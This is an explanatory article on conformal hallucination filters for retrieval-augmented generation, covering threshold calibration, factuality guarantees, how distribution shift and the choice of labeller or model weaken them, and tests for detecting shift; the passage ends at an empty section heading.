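# Robustness of hallucination filters to distribution shift and distracting passages in retrieval-augmented generation

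## How a claim filter works and what it promises

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals, along with the question it has to answer. A search component called the retriever finds the passages and adds them to the model's input. The passages supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training, and readers can check the answer against them. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as widespread in industrial applications.

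RAG reduces hallucination, in which a model makes fluent, confident statements that are false, but does not eliminate it. The model can still misread a passage, combine two facts that do not belong together, or fill a gap with something from its training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* that retrieval alone gives no statistical guarantee that the final answer is correct.

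A hallucination filter is meant to add such a guarantee after the model has written an answer. The filter splits the answer into single factual statements, or claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set of earlier questions and answers in which people or another model have labelled every claim as factual or false. The operator chooses a probability in advance, such as 90%, and if new questions resemble the calibration questions closely enough, filtered answers will be free of false claims at least that often. This procedure is called conformal filtering, after conformal prediction, the statistical method that supplies the threshold rule.

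### One answer, step by step

In one of the example cases that Chen and colleagues wrote for the model that labels claims, the request is for a one-paragraph biography of Michael Scott. The retrieved passage describes him as a fictional character in the sitcom *The Office*, played by Steve Carell, who manages the Scranton branch of a paper company, Dunder Mifflin, for most of the series. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, reads the request and the passage and produces a short paragraph.

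Next a parser, usually another call to a language model, breaks the paragraph into claims. Chen and colleagues instruct the parser to write statements that are as small as possible, do not overlap, name their subject and contain no pronouns. The scorer receives each claim alone, so it could not tell who "he" is in "he managed the branch". Suppose the paragraph yields four claims, with the invented scores below.

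| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Scott is a character in *The Office* | 0.97 | factual |
| Steve Carell plays Michael Scott | 0.93 | factual |
| Michael Scott manages the Scranton branch of Dunder Mifflin | 0.71 | factual |
| Michael Scott founded the Michael Scott Paper Company | 0.64 | false |

With a threshold of 0.80, the filter keeps the top two claims and deletes the others, including a true one. A merger, also a language model, then writes the remaining claims up as prose. The theory assumes that the merger neither adds nor drops a claim, and the prompts in use instruct it to do neither. When no claims remain, the merger of Chen and colleagues returns an empty string. In an earlier biography prompt, Mohri and Hashimoto, who devised the method, instead had the model reply that it did not know enough to respond fully.

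The last row of the table names a paper company that Michael Scott does found in the series. Chen and colleagues still give this claim to their labelling model as an example of a false one, because the passage mentions only Dunder Mifflin. In a RAG filter, "factual" usually has the narrower meaning of "supported by the reference text".

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates labels from scores. It uses one function to label a claim as factual or not by comparing it with the reference, and another to estimate how likely the claim is to be wrong and rank it. The calibration set has labels, but a new answer has only scores, so how well the filter works depends on how well the scores predict the labels.

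Most claim scorers belong to one of three families. Entailment models are small classifiers trained to decide whether one text supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another, and they compare the claim with the retrieved passages. Language-model confidence scorers prompt a model to rate the claim, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding-similarity scorers turn the question, the claim and each passage into vectors and measure how close the vectors are. The guarantee holds for any scorer, even a random one, but with a bad scorer the filter must delete many true claims to catch the false ones.

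### Setting the threshold

Calibration begins by reducing each labelled answer to one number, the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are factual. This number is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim. For the Michael Scott answer it is 0.64, because a threshold of 0.64 or higher removes the false claim and a lower one keeps it. The number of other false claims in the answer doesn't matter. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, assign it minus infinity.

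Write r₁, …, rₙ for these numbers over n calibration answers, and α for the error rate the operator will tolerate, so that 1−α is the target factuality. The filter's threshold is the k-th smallest of the n numbers, where

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The filter keeps every claim that scores above the threshold. (Some versions also keep claims that score exactly at it. With no ties among the scores the two versions agree, and experimenters add a tiny random number to each score to make sure of that.)

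With a calibration set of 50 answers and a target of 90%, (50+1) × 0.90 is 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest number. For 95%, the product is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest number, the second largest in the set. For 99%, the product is 50.49, which rounds up to 51, but the set has only 50 numbers. The threshold must then be infinity to meet the target, and since no claim scores above infinity, the filter removes every claim from every answer. A set of 50 can support a finite threshold for targets up to 50/51, or about 98%. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration answers.

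The extra 1 in n+1 counts the new answer, whose highest-scoring false claim has an unknown score. If the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, that score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th smallest of the 50 calibration scores is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%, and in that case the filter removes every false claim in the new answer. Taking 90% of 50 would select the 45th smallest score instead, which lowers the chance to 45/51, or 88.2%, below the 90% target.

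At strict targets the threshold depends on very few answers. Rehman and Yeh calibrate on 30, which puts the 90% threshold at the 28th number and the 95% threshold at the 30th, the largest. At the 95% target, one highly rated falsehood in one calibration answer therefore determines how much the filter deletes from every future answer. At lenient targets the filter may have little to delete. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, 85.33% of the language model GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before any filtering, so with a target of 80% the filter kept 98.22% of the claims.

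### What the guarantee covers

For a new question, the filter guarantees a probability of at least 1−α that every claim left in the answer is factual. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) prove this lower bound for exchangeable data in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They also prove an upper bound of 1−α + 1/(n+1), which holds when the scores have no ties and deleting claims can only make an answer safer. With 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, the probability therefore lies between 90% and just under 92%. The filter may still delete many true claims to reach that level.

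The target is the share of answers that contain no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) stresses that this is different from the share of factual claims within an answer, and the two can differ widely. If a filter leaves one false claim in every ten-claim answer, 90% of the claims it outputs are true, but none of its answers pass. A filter meets a 90% target exactly when it leaves no false claims in nine answers out of ten, even if every claim in the tenth is false.

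*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, instead bounds the expected share of false claims among those the filter keeps, counting the share as zero if it keeps none. A user who reads one long report may prefer this guarantee, while a user who will act on each answer as a whole has more use for the stricter one. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove an intermediate version, in which an answer passes if a chosen fraction of its claims is factual. They tried fractions from 0.7 to 0.9 and found that this let the filter keep few additional claims.

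The probability is also an average over both questions and possible calibration sets. A filter with 90% factuality overall might reach 99% on an easy half of the questions and 81% on a hard half. Similarly, one calibration set of 50, drawn once and used for a year, may have given a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto note both limits.

The promise also depends on how the claims are labelled. Chen and colleagues use a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, to decide which claims are factual. On 200 claims from biographies, the model agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model as a judge, which is reasonable if the standard is human agreement. But the students disagreed on more than one in four claims, so a promise of 95% factuality is in practice a promise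 about a particular labeller's verdicts.

### The original experiments

Conformal prediction normally outputs a set of candidate answers, made just large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto developed their method by asking how this could apply to a model that outputs a single text. They attached to each text the set of all statements that would imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the true statement that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A vaguer text has a larger set because more statements would imply it. The method therefore enlarges the set by making the text less specific, most simply by deleting claims.

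Mohri and Hashimoto tested the idea on GPT-4, without retrieval. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three collections: biography requests from FActScore, a benchmark for factual precision; questions people had typed into Google, from Natural Questions; and competition problems from MATH, where each step of a solution counts as a claim. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that the filter kept. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims by hand, checking them with Google searches, because they had found extensive errors in the crowd-sourced labels of earlier work. They counted a claim as correct if it was factual or subjective, but not if it was false or unverifiable.

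They compared several scorers. The best usable scorer had GPT-4 answer the same request five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim, on the theory that an invented detail will not recur. The second best asked GPT-4 directly for its confidence. For reference, they also tested random scores, scores based on position in the answer, and an oracle with access to the labels.

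To test the guarantee, they randomly split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring factuality on the other. On average, measured factuality was close to the target. Results from single splits varied more, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers. The close average suggests that the mathematics and code are sound, but it is weak evidence that the guarantee would hold in deployment, because two random halves of one pool are exchangeable by construction.

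The amount of text the filter kept is the more informative result. Without a filter, only 25 to 30% of the biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. At this 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter shortened most answers rather than keeping some whole and deleting the rest. On Natural Questions, factuality rose from 78% to 93%, and the filter deleted about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, 75% of the unfiltered solutions were correct throughout. Removing roughly a tenth of the steps raised that by about 15 points, and the highest reported level is 95%.

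One of their MATH examples shows that a filter can remove an error but cannot correct it. The problem asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term wrongly and answered 3i. The filter removed the faulty step, and the merged output stopped at i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but leaves the reader to finish the sum.

The same example suggests a broader problem with filtering reasoning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that judging each claim separately works for recalling facts, as in a biography, but fails when a statement depends on earlier ones for its justification. A proof missing its third line may contain only true statements and still fail to establish its conclusion. Later work therefore requires the remaining steps to form a coherent chain, but this means knowing which steps depend on which.

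### Measuring what survives

An empty answer contains no false claims, so by convention it counts as factual. The guarantee depends mathematically on this convention, because otherwise no threshold could be certain to make an answer safe. However, the convention also lets an operator meet any factuality target by deleting every claim. Researchers report other measures alongside factuality to detect this.

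The table compares three ways of treating ten hypothetical answers, each with four true claims and one false one. In the middle column, the filter removes every claim from four answers. It keeps two true claims in each of the other six, and in one of those six it also keeps the false claim.

| Measure | Definition | No filter | Partial filter | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Share of answers with no false claim left | 0% | 90% | 100% |
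| Power | Average share of true claims that survive | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims that survive | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Claim retention | Average share of all claims that survive | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers that keep at least one claim | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Factuality among non-empty answers | Empirical factuality, leaving out empty answers | 0% | 83% | undefined |

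A filter that deletes every claim scores perfectly on empirical factuality and the false positive rate, but poorly on power, claim retention and the non-empty rate. Chen and colleagues introduced the measures in the last two rows, among others, and call the bottom one non-vacuous empirical factuality. A good filter should have high power but moderate claim retention, because it should delete the false claims.

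A simple identity, which Rehman and Yeh write out, connects the measures:

empirical factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × factuality among non-empty answers

In the middle column that is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.83, or 0.90. Of the 90 points, 40 come from silence.

Empty answers can account for much more of a real filter's factuality score. Rehman and Yeh studied multi-hop RAG, where the system searches up to three times and builds each new query on what it has found. They filtered answers from GPT-4o-mini with an embedding-similarity scorer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, a 95% target produced an empirical factuality of 97.2%, but only 10.8% of the answers still had any content. Empty answers thus account for 89.2 of the 97.2 points. Of the answers with content, 78.48% were fully supported, so about one in five contained an unsupported claim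 despite the 95% target.

Their later study used agentic RAG, in which the language model decides whether to search again or stop. The models tested included GPT-6 Luna. The table compares the two studies at the 95% target.

| Model and retrieval | Questions | Non-empty rate | Claim retention | Factuality among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | HotpotQA | 10.80% | 5.16% | 78.48% |
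| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | Natural Questions | 9.70% | 4.41% | 71.72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | TriviaQA | 48.43% | 31.09% | 95.05% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | HotpotQA | 36.47% | 23.57% | 95.23% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | Natural Questions | 17.23% | 10.72% | 89.14% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | TriviaQA | 51.20% | 43.16% | 95.56% |

The figures for GPT-6 Luna are better in every row, but the model and the retrieval procedure changed together, so the table doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Even with the newer model, more than four in five answers to Natural Questions were blank after filtering. The remaining output was more reliable than the unfiltered output, of which 65.33% was fully supported, but a user might reasonably prefer the longer, unfiltered answers even if they need some checking.

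A stricter target does not always make the remaining answers more factual. For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, factuality among non-empty answers rose from 76.91% at an 80% target to 85.07% at 92.5%, then fell to 78.48% at 95%. On Natural Questions, it peaked at the 85% target and then declined. This is probably because some false claims score near the very top, so they make up a larger share of the remaining claims once the threshold is high enough. The samples are small. Each configuration had 60 questions, split repeatedly into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, so a non-empty rate near 10% means about three answers per test half.

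An answer can also keep several true claims and miss the point of the question. To measure this, Chen and colleagues define sufficient correctness as the share of answers that contain enough correct information, checked against the reference text, for a reader to infer what the question asked for. This measure is less strict than requiring a word-for-word match with an expected answer, and it works for open-ended requests such as biographies, which have no single right answer. In their tests, giving the generator a reference text raised sufficient correctness across models and datasets. On biographies of little-known people, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, with a reference, did about as well as the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

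Sufficient correctness after filtering can be low because the generator's answer never contained the needed facts or because the filter deleted them. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues divide the number of filtered answers that are sufficient by the number of unfiltered answers that were, and call the ratio conditional sufficient correctness. They report that it equalled or exceeded plain sufficient correctness throughout their experiments, but this follows from the definitions, because the two measures share a numerator and the conditional one has a denominator that is no larger. The size of the gap is informative. It was wide on MATH, where small models often failed to produce a sufficient solution for the filter to preserve.

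## Why the promise depends on exchangeable data

The claims in a new answer are unlabelled, so the filter applies a threshold that worked on earlier answers. The proof that this is sound requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists two common sources of exchangeable data: independent draws from one distribution, and random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable quantities all have the same distribution, but they can depend on each other. In one of the book's examples, two variables each equal 0 or 1, with probability 3/8 for each of the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) and 1/8 for each of (0,0) and (1,1). The variables are dependent because knowing one changes the odds for the other, but they are still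 exchangeable because swapping them leaves the joint probabilities the same.

### The rank argument

Call the score of an answer's highest-scoring false claim its top false score. The filter removes every false claim exactly when this score is no higher than the threshold. If no two scores are equal, the proof takes four steps:

1. Put the n calibration scores and the new answer's score in a single list and sort it.
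2. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at or below it exactly when it takes one of the k lowest places in the combined list. This holds for any numbers at all.
3. If the n+1 answers are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take each of the n+1 places.
4. The chance that it takes one of the k lowest is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α, and a false claim survives with probability at most α.

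The third step holds because exchangeability makes every order of the 51 scores equally likely. If we know the scores but not which answer each came from, each score is therefore equally likely to belong to the new answer.

The third step is the one that fails when the new answer comes from a different distribution. In the earlier example with 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, a false claim survives when the new score ranks in the top five, which normally has a 9.8% chance of happening. Suppose users move to a subject on which the generator produces convincing false details, making the new score twice as likely to rank in the top five. Factuality then drops to about 80%. If every new score exceeded all the calibration scores, every filtered answer would contain a false claim. The operator would not notice, because the threshold depends only on the calibration set.

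A shift can also lower the new scores, in which case the filter exceeds its target and deletes more true claims than necessary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the scores without further assumptions.

### How much a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues isolated the effect of exchangeability using 3,444 records of electricity prices, demand and transfers in two Australian states. They built conformal intervals meant to contain the amount of electricity transferred 90% of the time. The intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time with the records in time order, and 89.9% of the time with the same records randomly shuffled. The transfers had been noisier in the middle of the period, so intervals built on earlier records were too narrow.

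A simple bound limits the loss. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from a distribution P, and the new score is an independent draw from Q. "The new score exceeds the threshold" is one such event, so

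probability that a false claim survives ≤ α + total variation distance between P and Q.

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, factuality is at least 85%.

This bound is often looser than necessary, because total variation covers every possible event, while a filter fails only when a score lies above a cutoff. The loss in factuality can instead be bounded by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Suppose calibration scores are equally likely to be 0.00, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98, and deployment scores are equally likely to be 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. The two distributions share no value, so their total variation distance is 1 and the first bound guarantees nothing. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.02, so factuality can fall by at most two percentage points. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*,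 Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove bounds using a variant of this distance that is never larger than total variation.

Both bounds assume independent answers and a uniform calibration set. Barber and colleagues drop both assumptions. Let R be the list of all n+1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score trade places. They prove that

loss of factuality ≤ (1/(n+1)) × the sum over i of the total variation distance between R and Rⁱ.

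For exchangeable data, every term is zero. For independent answers, each term is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new one. The factor of 2 appears because a swap moves two items. If d is 0.05 for all 50 calibration answers, the bound allows a loss of 9.6 points, about twice what the simple bound allows for the same shift. But it also covers calibration sets in which some answers have shifted more than others. If 10 of the 50 answers predate a change that makes d equal to 1, and the other 40 match deployment, the loss is at most 10/51, or 19.6 points.

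The bound can be small even for data that are far from exchangeable as a whole. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence of labels in which the chance of a 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. Given a long enough sequence, a statistician could almost certainly tell it from any exchangeable one. The loss is still at most four times the deviation from one half, because swapping two labels barely changes the distribution of the sequence.

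*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) analyzes a model in which the scores are the absolute values of normally distributed errors. If the errors are 10% larger in deployment than in calibration, coverage falls about three percentage points short of a 90% target. This loss hardly changed when the calibration set grew from 50 to 1,000 examples, because more data from the wrong distribution only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. Claim scores do not follow this model, but the same reasoning applies to them.

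In deployment, an operator can rarely calculate any of these bounds. The distances depend on top false scores, which can't be found without labels for the new answers. With enough labels to estimate the distances, the operator could measure factuality directly. Barber and colleagues call their guarantee meaningless if the bound is extremely large, and they recommend the method where some prior knowledge suggests that the shift is small. They write that it is an open question whether anyone can determine from the data that the target still holds. The loss is also added to the error rate, so it matters most at strict targets. A loss of five points raises a 10% error rate to 15% and a 1% error rate to 6%.

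### Telling a shift from an unlucky calibration set

Even without distribution shift, a filter can miss its target, because an operator normally has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. If the scores are continuous and drawn independently from one distribution, the filter's long-run factuality varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. For 50 answers and a 90% target, this is Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. About 43% of such calibration sets result in long-run factuality below 90%.

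| Calibration answers | k | Mean factuality | Standard deviation | Chance of factuality below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Rehman and Yeh's calibration sets of 30 belong in the first row. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which is far more than anyone is likely to label by hand, one claim at a time.

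Measuring factuality on a finite test set adds a second source of random variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, for independent data, the measured factuality follows a beta-binomial distribution. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution for exchangeable data and shows that, for a given test set size, it depends only on the target and the number of calibration answers. With 25 calibration and 25 test answers, the standard deviation is about 7 points at a 90% target and 11 points at 80%. The 9 points that Mohri and Hashimoto observed across their random splits are therefore about what chance alone would produce.

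Suppose an operator calibrates on 50 answers, later labels 50 new ones, and finds that only 40 of them (80%) are free of false claims after filtering. Without any shift, a result this bad or worse would occur about 7% of the time, or about 3% with 1,000 calibration answers. One such result from an audit of this size is a reason to label more answers, but it does not prove a shift.

### Changes in the questions and changes in the labels

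The remedy for a real shift depends on what changed. The earlier filter had 99% factuality on the easy half of the questions and 81% on the hard half. Covariate shift would occur if hard questions grew to three-quarters of the traffic. Average factuality would fall to 85.5%, although the filter would work as well as before on each kind of question. Concept shift would occur if the mix stayed the same but more of the high-scoring claims on hard questions were now false. If that lowered factuality on hard questions to 72%, the average would again be 85.5%.

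*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines covariate shift for claim filters. The distribution of inputs, each consisting of a prompt, a response and its claims, may change over time, but the distribution of factuality labels for a given input must stay the same. The definition also requires a finite upper limit on the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in calibration. A topic that could never have appeared in the calibration data violates this condition.

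Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct for their inputs, so an operator can in principle give more weight to the calibration answers that resemble current traffic, using new inputs but no new labels. Under concept shift, the old labels are misleading, and the operator needs new labels to measure how far off they are.

In RAG, the two kinds of shift are hard to separate until the operator decides what "factual" means. Suppose a shop allows returns within 30 days, but an old page in its document collection says 60. After an update to the search index, the retriever starts retrieving the old page, and the generator writes that customers have 60 days. The claim is false, but the page supports it, so an entailment scorer that compares the two will give the claim a high score and the filter will keep it. The filter has then met its promise if "factual" means "supported by the retrieved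 text", but not if it means "true".

| Event | "True in the world" label for a given claim | "Supported by the retrieved text" label for the same claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about returns more often | unchanged | unchanged |
| The retriever returns an outdated page | unchanged | can change |
| The shop changes its policy but not its documents | can change | unchanged |

The first event is a covariate shift under either definition. The second is a concept shift for the support label if the input excludes the retrieved passages, as in Hu and colleagues' definition. If the input includes the passages, the second event is a covariate shift, because whether a given text supports a given claim has not changed. For the truth label, the retriever's error doesn't change whether each claim is true, but it does change how likely a high-scoring claim is to be true. Claims scoring near 0.95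 may have been almost all true before the update, and many may now be false. For a method that uses only scores, this is a concept shift.

Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming an oracle retriever, which always finds text that contains the true answer or lets a reader deduce it. Under that assumption, a true claim can still lack support, as with the Michael Scott Paper Company, but text that supports a false answer should be rare. A deployed retriever may miss the text needed to find the true answer, and it may return text that supports a false one more often.

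### What breaks exchangeability in practice

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, assume that complete records are exchangeable, each containing a prompt, a response, the claims parsed from the response and the annotations of those claims. A change to any of these parts, or to the process that produces it, can therefore invalidate the threshold.

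Prompts change with events and with users. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Reimer and colleagues, who found that the frequency of Covid-19 terms in user queries rose and fell sharply during the pandemic. Hu and colleagues also cite changes in who the users are, and they found fast-moving topics in their own collection of real chatbot prompts.

The way an operator collects calibration data can have the same effect even if nothing changes over time. Barber and colleagues give the example of election night, when forecasters have results only from counties that have reported. Reporting times depend on time zone and county size, so the early counties are not a random sample. Barber and colleagues mimicked this by using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the vote in 1,957 others. A company is in a similar position if it calibrates its filter on questions from a pilot group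 and then opens the system to all its customers.

An operator can change the responses by replacing the generator, which Chen and colleagues tested, or by editing its prompt. Even a request for longer answers can raise the failure rate, because longer answers can contain more false claims, and an answer fails if even one passes the filter. Suppose each false claim independently has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold. An answer with five false claims then fails 9.6% of the time, and one with ten fails 18.3%. A new claim splitter could also change the failure rate on the same text, because it might split one false sentence into three false claims or merge a false detail into a larger claim that scores differently.

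Annotations change with the labeller. The two graduate students in the study by Chen and colleagues often disagreed, so if one labels the calibration set and the other audits the output, the threshold may miss its target. This is a concept shift, even if the questions, answers and scores stay the same.

Operators can also break exchangeability by tuning the system on the calibration set. The proof requires the scorer to be fixed without using the calibration answers. If operators rewrite the scorer's prompt until it gives low scores to the false claims in those answers, the threshold will be too low for new answers.

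Conversations raise a separate problem, because their turns depend on each other. A model that gets a date wrong in its first reply may repeat it in the next three. Ramos and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which calibration scores come in clusters of identical values, so that each cluster counts as one observation. Fifty turns from ten five-turn conversations would then count as only ten independent answers. For a new conversation, mean factuality at a 90% target would still be 90.9%, but the chance that a given calibration set yields less than 80% would rise to 11%, from about 2% with fifty independent answers. Real turns are less alike than this. An operator can avoid the dependence within the calibration set by using one randomly chosen turn from each conversation, though this makes the set smaller.

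### Testing for a loss of exchangeability

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe permutation tests, which compare the data with shuffled copies of themselves. Suppose an operator has the top false scores of 50 calibration answers and 50 recent ones. The operator computes a statistic for how much the two groups differ, then pools the 100 scores, shuffles them 999 times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. If c of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1+c)/1,000. If the data are exchangeable, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

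Any statistic gives a valid test, but a poor choice will miss real shifts. The difference between the two group means fails here because answers with no false claims have a top false score of minus infinity. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, and it can also detect changes other than a general rise or fall.

The operator needs labels to compute top false scores, but the same test also works on quantities that need no labels, such as question length or the average claim score. Testing these quantities can reveal covariate shift. However, it may raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect factuality, and it will miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

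An operator who repeats a permutation test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Conformal test martingales allow continuous monitoring while limiting the overall false-alarm rate. Each new answer receives a p-value based on its rank among all the answers so far. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling against that uniformity, starting with a capital of 1. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, where a small p means an unusually high top false score. A p of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and a p of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a capital of 100 is strong evidence of a shift.

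A bet of this kind responds mainly to a change in the average p-value. *Betting on Moments* (2026) identifies the same limitation in a standard method, the Simple Jumper, and adds bets that respond to changes in spread and shape. Such changes matter for filters. If more answers have either no false claims or very convincing ones, the average rank might hardly move, but more false claims would get through the filter.

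*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports a more serious weakness, from simulations with a classifier. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted data were exchangeable among themselves. Detection improved when the shift came early in deployment, after some unshifted data, but only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. A filter's operator should therefore start the sequence with the calibration answers, to give the test a baseline of normal behaviour, and should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing has changed.

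*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) constructs a martingale that separates two kinds of shift. It is the product of one part that detects concept shift and another that detects label shift, a change in how common each label is. Both parts need the true labels, but Hu and colleagues note that in the deployment they study, no labels arrive after the model answers. To test for concept shift, an operator has to draw a random sample of recent answers and have their claims labelled by the same standard as the calibration set.

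## What happens when the questions, the subject or the model changes

A covariate shift as simple as a new mix of easy and hard questions can make a filter miss its target. Suppose the filter leaves a false claim in 4% of answers to easy questions and in 22% of answers to hard ones. If two thirds of the questions are easy, the overall error rate is

2/3 × 4% + 1/3 × 22% = 10%,

and the filter meets a 90% target. If two thirds are hard, and nothing changes within either group, the error rate is

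1/3 × 4% + 2/3 × 22% = 16%,

and factuality falls to 84%.

A change of mix alone cannot push the error rate above 22%, the rate on hard questions. If the error rate in an audit is 30%, and chance can't explain the gap, something else has changed too. An operator who knows the error rate in each group can calculate the rate expected from the new mix and compare it with the audit. But the group rates are hard to estimate, because if two thirds of the questions are easy, a calibration set of 50 has only about 17 hard ones, and the filter fails on just three or four of them. Recalibrating on the new mix brings the average back to 90%, but it also raises the threshold for easy questions, so the filter removes claims from their answers that were safe to keep.

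Isolating this kind of shift requires varying the proportions and holding everything else fixed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes such a design, with trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The calibration set has 819 of each. The proportions in each test set are random, and about four in five test sets take at least 90% of their questions from one collection. In deployment, the mix rarely changes alone; for example, an operator may replace the model in the same month that a new group of customers arrives.

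### Calibrating on another model's answers

Chen and colleagues tested reusing a calibration set already labelled for a different model, which would save an operator a lot of labelling. They had three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct) answer questions from the FActScore biographies, 1,050 MATH problems (MATH-1K) and 1,000 Natural Questions (NQ-1K). They set the filter's threshold using either a borrowed calibration set of human-labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto or a matched set of 50 randomly chosen queries that the open model had answered itself. Each open model served as both the generator and the confidence scorer, and Chen and colleagues also tried several entailment scorers.

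They plot the results as curves, which show the following directions:

- **Qwen3-4B.** With the borrowed set, factuality could fall below the target, especially at strict targets, and the drop was large on MATH-1K. Some entailment scorers still met the target but had much lower power.
- **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.** Factuality often missed the target on all three collections. The entailment scorers that had looked robust with Qwen3-4B did worse here.
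- **SmolLM2-360M-Instruct.** Factuality again missed the target, mainly on NQ-1K and MATH-1K.

When an entailment scorer met the target with the borrowed set, it was because the threshold was too high, so checking only factuality would have made the scorer seem robust.

Chen and colleagues conclude that operators must calibrate with the same generator and scorer that they will deploy. The advice about the scorer is easy to justify, because different scorers use different scales. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines three scores computed from the same entailment model's output. Suppose the model gives a 30% probability that a text supports a claim, 10% that it contradicts the claim and 60% that it does neither. The entailment score is 0.30, the non-contradiction score is 0.90, and the "contrasted" score,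 which leaves out the neutral share, is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 would keep this claim under the non-contradiction score and delete it under the other two.

The entailment scorers give the best evidence about the effect of changing the generator, because they are separate classifiers that stay the same when the generator changes. For a given collection and target, the 50 GPT-4 answers should therefore yield the same entailment threshold whether Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes the test answers. If that threshold is safe for one model but not the other, the difference must come from the test answers, because the scorer, the calibration set and the labeller are unchanged.

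### What else differed between the calibration sets

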